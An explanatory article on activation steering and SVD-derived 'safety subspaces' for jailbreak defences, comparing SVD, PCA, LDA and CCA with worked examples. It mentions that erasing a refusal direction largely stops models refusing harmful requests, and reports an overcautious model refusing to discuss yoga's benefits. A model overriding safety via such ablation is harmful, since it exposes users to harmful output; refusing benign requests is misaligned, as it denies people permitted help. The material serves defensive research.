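# Low-rank safety subspaces in activation steering: does the best reconstruction also isolate harm?

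## What are steering vectors and safety subspaces?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An operator with access to these can add another list to them, called a steering vector. A suitable vector makes the model flatter users more, sound gloomier, or refuse more requests. Increasing refusal interests people who build defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse.

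Steering vectors are noisy, so some of these defences clean them before use. They keep mainly the part of the vector that lies along a small set of directions in activation space, which are assumed to carry the safety-relevant signal. The space these directions span is called a "safety subspace". The usual tool for finding it is singular value decomposition (SVD), a matrix factorisation that ranks directions by how much of the data lies along each. This ranking does not measure harm, so a direction can rank highly and have little to do with whether a request is dangerous.

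### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers as communicating through one running vector per token, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training. Each layer then makes two additions. Attention, the component that moves information between tokens, contributes a vector a, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, contributes a vector m. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of where refusals arise, uses the same split. If x enters the layer, then

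x′ = x + a + m

leaves it. Because the layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and every earlier contribution. Whatever an operator adds at layer 13 travels on to all the later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention layer, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering. But a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and dozens of layers share the stream, so Elhage and colleagues expect it to be crowded. A small part of the stream that carries a safety signal may well carry other information too.

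Single coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every layer's weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore describe steering in terms of directions rather than single coordinates, such as coordinate 512.

### How to compute a steering vector and add it

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses one prompt for the property the output should have, such as love, and another for its opposite, such as hate. The steering vector is the first prompt's activations minus the second's at one layer. However, a vector made from a single pair also reflects many incidental differences between the prompts.

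Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each of their pairs consists of the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. They record the activations at the letter and compute

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

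where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two versions of question i and N is the number of questions. Most of what the two versions share cancels in the subtraction, and the averaging dampens much of the rest. The result is a difference in means: the average activation on one class of examples minus the average on the other. The same calculation works without pairs, for instance on a heap of harmful prompts and a heap of harmless ones.

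While the model generates text, the operator replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and its sign determines whether the vector strengthens or suppresses the behaviour. Steering can produce a bad response when the vector doesn't suit the prompt. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) applied a positive-sentiment vector to a model and asked it to comfort someone whose dog had died. The model described the loss as a joyful occasion.

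Steering affects some behaviours more than others. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to answers showing corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let its developers change it. This was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering barely changed the score for sycophancy, and adding the vector lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. The sycophancy vector did change the free-text answers of the smaller 7B model. Asked whether people should eat only dessert, the model agreed enthusiastically when the vector was added and advised against it when the vector was subtracted. Larger values of the multiplier α made the text worse, so the researchers kept α small.

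There is a mathematical reason to prefer the difference in means, v. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) show that adding v to every negative example brings it closer to its positive partner, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This result is about activations and does not directly establish what the model will write after steering.

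### Directions, subspaces and two opposite projections

A direction is a vector of length one. The dot product bᵀh, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, measures how much of an activation h lies along a direction b. Steering researchers often assume that features such as sentiment or truthfulness correspond to directions, and that the dot product measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) calls the strong form of this assumption, that practically all features work this way, almost certainly false for transformers. A lot of evidence supports the weaker claim that some features approximately do.

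Two features can be controlled independently if their directions are at right angles, because moving along one direction doesn't change the projection onto the other. Otherwise, the features are entangled. Braun cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

A subspace is the set of all vectors we can build by combining a few directions. One direction gives a line, two give a plane, and k give a k-dimensional subspace, provided that none of them is a combination of the others. "Low-rank" means that k is small compared with the width of the stream. To calculate with a subspace, we choose k vectors that span it, all of length one and at right angles to each other, and write them as the columns of a matrix B. We can then use B for two operations.

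- Projecting v onto the subspace gives BBᵀv. The product Bᵀv measures v along each of the k directions, and multiplying by B turns those k measurements back into a full-length vector. Everything outside the subspace disappears.
- Projecting the subspace out of v gives v − BBᵀv. Everything inside the subspace disappears.

Suppose a steering vector has only two entries, v = (10, 5), and the subspace has a single direction, b = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of v and b is 6 + 4 = 10, so projecting v onto the subspace gives 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). Projecting the subspace out of v leaves (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3). These two results are perpendicular and add up to v, so their squared lengths, 100 and 25, add up to the squared length of v, 125. Projecting onto the subspace therefore keeps 80% of the squared length, and projecting the subspace out keeps 20%.

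Projecting a vector onto a subspace and projecting the subspace out are opposite operations, but researchers have described both as removing harm. In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) project a steering vector onto an SVD subspace, amplify that part and shrink the rest, and write that this "removes harmful generation signals". In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) start with steering vectors for other behaviours, such as self-awareness, which can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect. They learn a direction that carries the damage and project it out. The procedures do not contradict each other, because SafeSteer's subspace is supposed to contain the part to keep, while Li and Kasneci's contains the part to remove. But a reader who sees only the phrase "removes harm" cannot tell which formula was used, and the wrong one returns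 the part that the designers meant to discard.

Both of these methods edit the steering vector before adding it, so they don't change what the model's own activations already contain along the same directions. Projecting a subspace out of the activations themselves is more drastic, because later layers then lose that part of the signal whatever its source.

### The refusal direction

The idea that a few dimensions could capture safety owes much to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction controlled refusal. This direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. For example,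 with the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025, which found that families of directions can mediate refusal and that a model can represent a request's harmfulness along one direction while refusal depends on another. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, which ranged from crime and hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was only 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and of harmless prompts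 in nearly the same proportion. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. Evidently, vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects, so comparing their directions is not enough to predict what each will do.

### How researchers judge a defence

Three outcomes matter. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. General ability is the model's performance on tasks unrelated to safety, such as mathematics or factual questions. No single measure is enough, because a useless model that refuses every request still has a perfect attack success rate of zero.

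The figures depend on the prompts and the grader. Li and Kasneci measure false refusals on 100 ordinary instructions and 250 prompts from XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. A model may do well on one set and badly on the other. The grader is usually another language model that classifies answers as harmful or not, and research groups use different graders. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

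Steering strength also complicates comparisons between methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Besides attack success and false refusal, it measured language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, fluency, social bias and truthfulness. Increasing the steering strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage overall. The methods targeted general concepts rather than refusal in particular, so the result does not rule out a good safety defence. But a low attack success rate at one value of α describes the method at only that strength, and a fair comparison must also report the side effects there.

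### Three goals for one subspace

A designer can choose a k-dimensional safety subspace for different purposes. One is to reconstruct the activations, so that projecting them onto the subspace loses as little of their squared length as possible. An SVD finds the best subspace for this, by the Eckart–Young theorem. Another is to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, which requires labels and also depends on how widely the activations scatter within each class. A third is to change what the model does, which depends on how later layers respond to the steering vector. One subspace may not serve all three purposes.

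The earlier example shows how badly reconstruction and effect on behaviour can diverge. If the behaviour of interest depends on the first entry of the vector minus the second, the full vector (10, 5) scores 5. Its projection (6, 8) retains 80% of the squared length but scores −2, so it pushes the behaviour in the wrong direction. The discarded remainder (4, −3) scores 7.

Real models show milder versions of this. Im and Li compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the same differences, the direction along which they vary most. On a multiple-choice test of refusal with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, steering with the difference in means produced the intended answer 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the principal component. In their plots for corrigibility, the positive and negative examples differed along a line almost at right angles to the direction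 of most variance. These results do not yet settle the question for SVD defences, because principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding the directions of variation. This discards the shift that all the pairs have in common, whereas a plain SVD keeps it.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a low-rank subspace from the directions to which the model's choice between answer labels was most sensitive, then projected a steering vector onto it. The projected part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the measured effect. This effect was a pull towards particular answer labels, regardless of their meaning, and had nothing to do with safety. Still, the experiment shows that a part with a small share of a steering vector's squared length can produce nearly all of its effect, which is a problem for any method that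 decides what to keep by length alone.

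## What does the Eckart–Young theorem guarantee?

Keeping as much squared length as possible is a precise mathematical problem, and SVD solves it exactly. Suppose we record a model's activations on n prompts at one layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column for each dimension of the residual stream. SVD writes this matrix as a sum:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each vⱼ is a direction in activation space, perpendicular to all the other v's. Each uⱼ is a unit vector with one entry per prompt, and the u's are also perpendicular to each other. The singular values σⱼ are positive and in descending order, and σⱼ² is the sum of the squared components of the activations along vⱼ over all n prompts. The number of terms, r, is the rank of A, which is the number of independent directions its rows span.

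Stopping the sum after k terms gives the truncated SVD, Aₖ. Its rows are the original activations projected onto the subspace that v₁ to vₖ span. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to A. "Closer" refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For every matrix M of rank at most k,

‖A − M‖² ≥ σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + … + σᵣ²,

and Aₖ attains this minimum. The error is therefore exactly the sum of the discarded squared singular values, and v₁ to vₖ span the reconstruction-optimal subspace.

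The theorem comes from psychology. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, considered a table of many people's scores on a set of tests. Psychologists at the time assumed that a few underlying factors could account for most of such a table, which means that a low-rank matrix approximates it well. Li and Strang point out in *An elementary proof of Mirsky's low rank approximation theorem* that the mathematician Erhard Schmidt had published the same result in 1907.

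### Why truncation is optimal

For any k-dimensional subspace, we get the closest matrix to A whose rows lie in that subspace by projecting each row of A onto it, because a row's projection is the nearest point in the subspace. So we only need to compare subspaces, and the best one keeps the most squared length.

Let wⱼ be the squared length of vⱼ after projection onto the subspace. The subspace then keeps

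w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + … + wᵣσᵣ²

of the squared length of A. No weight wⱼ can exceed 1, since projecting a vector never lengthens it, and together the weights add up to at most k. The sum is therefore largest when the k largest singular values get a weight of 1 and the others get 0. This happens when the subspace contains v₁ to vₖ.

In 1960 Leon Mirsky extended the theorem to every unitarily invariant norm. Higham (2021), in *What Is a Unitarily Invariant Norm?*, defines these as the norms that stay the same when we multiply a matrix on either side by a unitary matrix, which for real numbers means a rotation or reflection. Such a norm depends only on the singular values. Besides the Frobenius norm, examples include the spectral norm (the largest singular value) and the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values).

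Li and Strang prove Mirsky's version using little more than the fact that a matrix of low rank must send some nonzero vectors to zero. The directions v₁ to vₖ₊₁ span k + 1 dimensions, so any matrix M of rank at most k sends some unit vector z in that span to zero. Then (A − M)z = Az, and the length of Az is at least σₖ₊₁, so the largest singular value of the error A − M is also at least σₖ₊₁. Repeating the argument with extra conditions on z shows that the second largest is at least σₖ₊₂, and so on. The error of the truncated SVD has exactly the singular values σₖ₊₁, σₖ₊₂ and so on, so none of them is larger than the corresponding singular value of A − M.

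Mirsky's extension lets a designer who prefers the spectral norm to the Frobenius norm keep the same subspace. But the norms it covers all treat every direction in activation space alike, since rotating the data doesn't change their values. An error measure that gave more weight to harm than to, say, prompt length would have to treat some directions differently, and the theorem would no longer apply.

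### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose a model has only two activations per prompt. Two harmful prompts give (6, 1) and (−6, 1), and two harmless ones give (6, −1) and (−6, −1). The total squared length is 144 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so the first axis is the best one-dimensional subspace for reconstruction. Projecting onto it keeps 97% of the total squared length but discards the second axis, which perfectly separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. After projection, both classes consist of the same two points, (6, 0) and (−6, 0), so they can't be distinguished.

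SVD could not have avoided this, because the matrix does not contain the labels. If we relabelled the prompts so that the first axis separated the classes, the SVD would not change, but its first axis would appear to detect harm very well.

The steering vector is also lost. It is the difference in means between the two classes, (0, 2), so its projection onto the first axis is zero. The guarantee covers the total over all the rows of A. It sets no minimum for any single row, and a steering vector usually isn't even a row of A. We therefore can't infer from the 97% how much of the steering vector the projection will keep.

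The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover the effect on behaviour, which depends on the later layers. Two models with identical activations at layer 13 but different later layers would have the same SVD subspace there, even if the same steering vector made one refuse and the other comply.

One could try to fix this by giving some entries of the matrix more weight than others, but the theorem requires equal weights. Xu, Yang and Wu (2025) note in *Weighted Low-Rank Approximation via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Manifolds* that the problem with arbitrary weights is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method solves every case. The designer would also need another way to find out which entries matter for safety.

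Eckart and Young left open whether their components could be interpreted as the independent factors behind differences in performance. They wrote that it would support this reading if two groups of people took the same tests and separate decompositions of their scores yielded the same vectors for the tests. The equivalent check for a safety subspace would be to compute it from two separate sets of prompts and compare the results. Agreement would show that the subspace is stable, but not that it is about harm, since a difference in topic or writing style could be just as stable.

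### Ties, near-ties and small samples

The best subspace is not always unique. If σₖ equals σₖ₊₁, we can replace vₖ with vₖ₊₁, or with any direction in the plane they span, without increasing the reconstruction error. Software will still return only one of these subspaces, although the others fit the data equally well.

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause similar trouble. To see why, it helps to look at the second-moment matrix, (1/n)AᵀA. The directions vⱼ are its eigenvectors, the vectors that it stretches without turning, and the stretching factors, or eigenvalues, are σⱼ²/n. Suppose that with unlimited data this matrix would be

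[4.1, 0; 0, 4],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The top direction is then the first axis. Now suppose that the sample we happen to have changes the two zeros to 0.05. This small error turns the top direction by 22.5 degrees. If the second eigenvalue had been 1 instead of 4, the same error would have turned it by less than one degree.

The stability of the top k-dimensional singular subspace depends on the gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁. If that gap is large enough, the subspace stays stable even though near-ties among the first k singular values can make the individual singular vectors unstable. A researcher who interprets individual vectors therefore needs gaps between more of the singular values than one who only projects onto the whole subspace.

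The problem is worse when there are few prompts and many dimensions. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, cite a genomics dataset with 59 observations of 21,225 variables, and they review research showing that in such settings a sample's directions may barely resemble the population's. They add that these results typically assume a few structured directions among very many noisy ones, which is the structure steering researchers often hope for. Those researchers commonly have hundreds of prompts for a stream with thousands of dimensions. A matrix with 200 rows has at most 200 non-zero singular values, so SVD cannot recover any part of the safety signal that lies outside the span of those 200 activations.

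### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation in the data. It first centres the data by subtracting the mean row from every row, then takes an SVD of the result. As Jolliffe and Cadima explain, the principal directions are the right singular vectors of the centred matrix (the v's above), and the variance along each is its squared singular value divided by n − 1. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the first k principal directions give the k-dimensional subspace that best fits the centred data.

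A common way to choose k is to keep enough directions to account for a fixed share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a usual, if subjective, threshold. One of their examples shows that this rule can discard a direction that separates two groups. The data are nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, *Kuehneotherium*, and possibly from a related animal. The first component reflects the overall size of a tooth and accounts for 78.8% of the variance, so the 70% rule would keep only that component. The second reflects tooth shape and accounts for 16.7%. In a plot of the two components, a compact cluster that probably belongs to one species sits below a broader group that probably doesn't, so it's mainly the second component that separates them.

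### What centring does to differences

Many steering methods work with differences between paired activations, so let D be a matrix whose n rows are differences dᵢ, each a harmful activation minus a harmless one. Their mean δ is the difference in means. Write each row as dᵢ = δ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the pair's deviation from the mean, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the differences, the average of eᵢeᵢᵀ. (Σ does not stand for a sum here.) Multiplying out gives

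dᵢdᵢᵀ = δδᵀ + δeᵢᵀ + eᵢδᵀ + eᵢeᵢᵀ.

When we average over all pairs, the two middle terms vanish because the deviations average to zero. What remains is

(1/n)DᵀD = Σ + δδᵀ.

Honeine (2014) states the same identity in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, writing the covariance as the second moment minus the mean term. An uncentred SVD of D finds the top eigenvectors of Σ + δδᵀ. Centred PCA finds those of Σ alone, so δ, the steering vector most researchers would want, no longer contributes.

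For example, suppose the differences have variance 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, with no correlation between the two, so that Σ = diag(1, 4).

- With δ = (3, 0), the second-moment matrix is diag(1 + 9, 4) = diag(10, 4). The uncentred SVD returns the first axis, which is the direction of δ. Centred PCA sees only diag(1, 4) and returns the second axis, at right angles to δ.
- With δ = (1, 0), the second-moment matrix is diag(2, 4). Now both methods return the second axis, and both miss δ completely.

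The switch happens when 1 + ‖δ‖² = 4, at a shift of about 1.73. Below that, the uncentred SVD returns pure noise, even though averaging the rows of D would recover δ. So an SVD of differences finds the mean shift only when the shift is large enough relative to the noise.

If δ doesn't lie along one of the axes of the noise, the top eigenvector lies between δ and the direction in which the noise varies most. For example, with δ = (2, 1) and a second-moment matrix of [5, 2; 2, 5], the top eigenvector is at 45 degrees to the first axis, while δ is at 27 degrees.

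Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, give a condition that guarantees a close match. In the present notation, let λmax and λmin be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ. The cosine of the angle between the first singular vector and δ is at least c, ignoring sign, whenever

‖δ‖² ≥ (λmax − λmin) / (1 − c²).

This is because the direction of δ has a second moment of at least λmin + ‖δ‖², while any direction whose cosine with δ is below c has a second moment of less than λmax + c²‖δ‖². With fewer pairs than dimensions, λmin is zero, so the bound guarantees a cosine of at least 0.9 only if ‖δ‖² is at least 5.3 times the largest variance, λmax. The bound is conservative, since for δ = (2, 1) it guarantees a cosine of only 0.63 when the actual value is 0.95.

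Kim and You also remark that their inequality becomes easier to satisfy as n grows, which is misleading as a general rule. The inequality uses the squared singular values of the centred data divided by n, and those squared values normally grow in proportion to n. More pairs of the same kind improve the estimates of Σ and δ, but they don't make the shift larger relative to the noise.

Keeping more than one direction makes it easier for the subspace to include the shift δ. If δ lies along an axis of the noise, that axis only has to be among the k directions with the largest second moments. The other k − 1 directions may then be mostly noise, and projecting a steering vector onto the subspace will keep any part of the vector that lies along them.

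### Which matrix goes in

Instead of using differences, a designer might pool the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, or use harmful prompts alone. Suppose the two classes are equally large, with means μ₊ (harmful) and μ₋ (harmless), so that δ = μ₊ − μ₋. Let m be the overall mean, W₊ the within-class covariance of the harmful prompts, and W the average of the two within-class covariances. By the same identity, the SVD ranks directions by the following matrices.

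| Rows of the matrix | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless activations, pooled | W + mmᵀ + ¼δδᵀ | W + ¼δδᵀ |
| Harmful activations only | W₊ + μ₊μ₊ᵀ | W₊ |
| Paired differences | Σ + δδᵀ | Σ |

Centring helps with pooled activations because it removes the overall mean m, which is common to all the prompts and unrelated to harm, and leaves the shift between the classes intact. But the mean of the matrix of differences is that shift, so centring hurts there by removing it.

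If m is large, the first direction of an uncentred SVD of pooled activations will lie roughly along it. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that in practice the top uncentred component is almost parallel to the mean. Jolliffe and Cadima note that centred and uncentred analyses often have many similar directions when the mean is large. Some practitioners therefore skip centring and discard the first singular vector instead, which Kim and You find approximately justified under certain conditions. For paired differences with a large mean shift, this shortcut would discard the direction the designer was looking for.

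Building the matrix from harmful prompts alone is the riskiest choice. After centring, the matrix contains only differences among harmful prompts, such as topic or length. Without centring, it also contains their mean μ₊, most of which may be activation that any prompt would produce. Either way, the matrix includes no harmless prompts for comparison, so SVD cannot identify what is specific to harm.

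Pairing increases the weight of the shift δ, even when the pairs are random. For independent pairs, Σ = 2W, so the uncentred second moment of the differences is proportional to W + ½δδᵀ, compared with W + ¼δδᵀ for centred pooled data. Well-matched pairs increase the weight further, because whatever the two prompts share cancels and Σ shrinks.

These choices are easy to overlook in software. EasySteer, the toolkit behind the sentiment experiment by Xu and colleagues, offers two PCA methods for paired prompts. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves half the difference and its negative. These vectors average to zero, so further centring changes nothing, and the result matches an uncentred SVD of the differences. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences directly. If the PCA routine centres its input, as standard ones do, it removes δ. With Σ = diag(1, 4)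 and δ = (3, 0), Center PCA would then return the direction of δ, and Diff PCA would return the perpendicular direction.

EasySteer does use the labels afterwards, to choose the vector's sign. It compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples and flips the vector if the negative average is higher. This can correct the sign of a useful direction, but it cannot rotate a direction towards δ. In the example, both classes have the same average projection onto Diff PCA's vector, so the comparison gives no basis for choosing a sign.

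## What do discriminant analysis and canonical correlation optimise, and when do they pick another subspace?

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) use the labels "harmful" and "harmless" to choose the direction itself, not just its sign. Unlike the difference in means, they also depend on how widely activations scatter within each class.

### Fisher's ratio

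Suppose we score each prompt by the dot product wᵀh of its activation h with some direction w, and we want harmful and harmless prompts to get different scores. The average scores of the two classes differ by wᵀδ, where δ is again the difference in means. A large gap is of little use, though, if the scores within each class vary even more. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, wanted to tell species of iris apart by their flowers, and he compared the gap with the spread inside each species. In squared form, the ratio is

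J(w) = (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀWw).

As before, W is the average within-class covariance, so wᵀWw is the variance of the scores within a class. The square root of J, usually written d′, is the number of within-class standard deviations between the two class averages.

To find the best w, we can rescale the space so that the scatter within classes is the same in every direction. Multiplying every activation by W^(−1/2), the inverse square root of W, does this. The within-class covariance becomes the identity matrix, which is why statisticians call the step whitening, and the difference in means becomes W^(−1/2)δ. If we write u = W^(1/2)w, the ratio turns into

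J = (uᵀW^(−1/2)δ)² / (uᵀu).

The denominator is now just the squared length of u, so the best u points along the whitened difference in means. Converting back to the original coordinates gives

w ∝ W⁻¹δ, with J = δᵀW⁻¹δ,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". LDA thus takes the difference in means and divides it, along each axis of the within-class scatter, by the variance along that axis. Noisy axes count for less and quiet axes for more.

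In steering research, Braun uses this direction to plot positive and negative activations and to measure how separable they are. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) steers with it, after computing δ and the within-class covariance from a model's activations on true and fallacious reasoning.

If both classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same covariance, we can convert d′ into an error rate. The best threshold is then halfway between the two average scores, and the share of prompts on the wrong side is Φ(−d′/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The error rate is 31% when d′ is 1, 16% when it is 2 and about 2% when it is 4.

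### A worked example

Let the two classes be equally common, with W = diag(100, 1) and δ = (4, 4). The classes differ equally along both axes, but the first axis has a hundred times the within-class variance of the second. The pooled covariance, which PCA uses, is

C = W + ¼δδᵀ = [104, 4; 4, 5].

Its top eigenvalue is 104.2 and its eigenvalues sum to 109, so the top principal component accounts for 96% of the variance. The table compares four directions. Its third column gives the share of δ's squared length that projecting δ onto each direction keeps.

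| Direction | Angle to the first axis | Share of δ kept | d′ | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | 2° | 54% | 0.42 | 42% |
| Difference in means | 45° | 100% | 0.80 | 35% |
| Second principal component | 92° | 46% | 3.56 | 4% |
| LDA | 89° | 51% | 4.02 | 2% |

Classifying along the top principal component is hardly better than guessing. The difference in means is only a little better, because its scores add the first axis's noise to the second axis's signal. LDA divides the first entry of δ by 100 and the second by 1, which gives (0.04, 4), so the first axis barely affects its scores.

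Discarding the component with 96% of the variance leaves the second principal component, which separates the classes nearly as well as LDA. It does slightly worse because the gap between the classes tilts the principal components by about two degrees, which adds some of the first axis's noise.

The share of δ that a projection retains is again a poor guide to d′. The top principal component retains 54% of δ and the LDA direction 51%, but the principal component's d′ is only about a tenth of the LDA direction's.

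### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) relates two sets of measurements of the same cases. Hotelling (1936) introduced the subject with the example of marksmen who stand side by side and fire at the same moment. Each makes his own errors, but they shoot in the same wind, so their misses are related. Each miss has a horizontal and a vertical component, so the correlation is between two vectors rather than two numbers.

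Call the two vectors x and y. CCA looks for a direction u for x and a direction v for y such that the scores uᵀx and vᵀy have the highest possible correlation. It then looks for a second pair with the highest correlation among scores that are uncorrelated with the first pair's, and so on. Let Σxx and Σyy be the covariance matrices of x and y, and let Σxy be their cross-covariance, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of xᵢ with yⱼ. The first pair maximises

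uᵀΣxy v, subject to uᵀΣxx u = 1 and vᵀΣyy v = 1.

The two constraints fix the variance of each score at 1, so that the covariance of the scores is also their correlation. If we whiten both sides by writing a = Σxx^(1/2)u and b = Σyy^(1/2)v, the problem becomes to maximise aᵀTb over unit vectors a and b, where

T = Σxx^(−1/2) Σxy Σyy^(−1/2).

The solution is the first pair of singular vectors of T, and later pairs solve the later steps. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado, 2024) proves this equivalence for invertible Σxx and Σyy. The singular values of T are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. Multiplying T's left singular vectors by Σxx^(−1/2) gives the directions u.

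The directions u generally aren't orthogonal, because CCA only requires their scores to be uncorrelated, so we must orthonormalise them before projecting onto their span.

### CCA with class labels is LDA

For a safety subspace, x can be the activation and y the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. With equally large classes, the variance of y is ¼, its covariance with the activation is ¼δ, and Σxx is the pooled covariance C. This makes T a single column, ½C^(−1/2)δ, with one singular value and one direction:

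u ∝ C⁻¹δ.

LDA has W where this formula has C, but the two vectors differ only in length. To see this, let λ = ¼δᵀW⁻¹δ, which is a quarter of the largest possible d′². Multiplying the LDA direction by C gives

C(W⁻¹δ) = (W + ¼δδᵀ)W⁻¹δ = δ + λδ = (1 + λ)δ,

so C⁻¹δ is W⁻¹δ divided by 1 + λ. The squared canonical correlation is ¼δᵀC⁻¹δ, and therefore

ρ² = λ/(1 + λ).

In the worked example, λ is 4.04 and ρ² is 0.80, so the best possible score has a correlation of 0.90 with the label.

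Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, derived the two-class result by least-squares regression. He gave each class a numerical label, regressed the label on the measurements, and showed that the coefficients are proportional to those of his discriminant. For 50 plants each of *Iris versicolor* and *Iris setosa*, with four measurements per flower, his figures correspond to λ = 26.3, which means the measurements explain 96% of the variance in the label.

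The same relation holds for any number of classes. Jose, Ottlik and colleagues (2020), in *Optimized Feature Space Learning for Generating Efficient Binary Codes for Image Retrieval*, credit the general proof to Maurice Bartlett in 1938. Let S be the between-class covariance, meaning the covariance of the class means weighted by class size. LDA solves Sw = λWw. The pooled covariance is C = W + S, so we can replace W with C − S and rearrange:

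(1 + λ)Sw = λCw, or C⁻¹Sw = [λ/(1 + λ)]w.

CCA between the activations and 0/1 columns, one per class, solves C⁻¹Su = ρ²u. It finds the same directions as discriminant analysis, in the same order.

CCA can sometimes find the LDA directions without labels. *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data* (2018) shows that the canonical directions are the LDA directions when two sets of measurements are related only because both depend on the class. *Self Supervised Correlation-based Permutations for Multi-View Clustering* (2024) builds a clustering method on a similar result. The condition is hard to meet for harmful prompts. For example, if we paired each prompt with a paraphrase, the two would match in topic as well as harmfulness, so CCA would also find directions for topic. The LDA directions would then be only some of the canonical directions, and we would need labels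 to pick them out.

### The same theorem with a different matrix

The Eckart–Young theorem applies to CCA as well, because CCA is itself a truncated SVD. Wells and colleagues spell out what it guarantees. Among all matrices M of rank at most k, the one that CCA produces minimises

‖Σxx^(−1/2) (Σxy − M) Σyy^(−1/2)‖.

CCA also gives a best low-rank approximation, but of the cross-covariance between activations and labels, with error measured after whitening. Whitening makes an error along a low-variance direction of activation space count more than an equal error along a high-variance one.

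We can also describe PCA and CCA as prediction. PCA minimises the error in reconstructing the activations from k scores. According to *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions* (2024), CCA minimises the error in predicting the whitened labels from the activations, using a coefficient matrix of limited rank.

An SVD of Σxy without whitening is a method between PCA and CCA. Wells and colleagues call it partial least squares, although that name covers a family of related methods. With one yes/no label, Σxy is ¼δ, so partial least squares returns the difference in means, which is the usual steering vector.

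| Method | Matrix that the SVD factorises | First direction with one yes/no label |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Centred activations | Direction of greatest variance |
| Partial least squares | Σxy | δ |
| CCA or LDA | Σxx^(−1/2) Σxy Σyy^(−1/2) | W⁻¹δ |

*Two-Manifold Problems* (2011) adds a further variant, reduced-rank regression, which whitens only one of the two sets of variables.

Whitening can make PCA produce the same scores as LDA, up to a constant factor. If we divide the first coordinate of the worked example by 10, W becomes the identity matrix and δ becomes (0.4, 4). The pooled covariance is then I + ¼δδᵀ, and its top eigenvector is the new δ, with a d′ of 4.02. This rescaling requires labels because W measures the scatter around each class's own mean.

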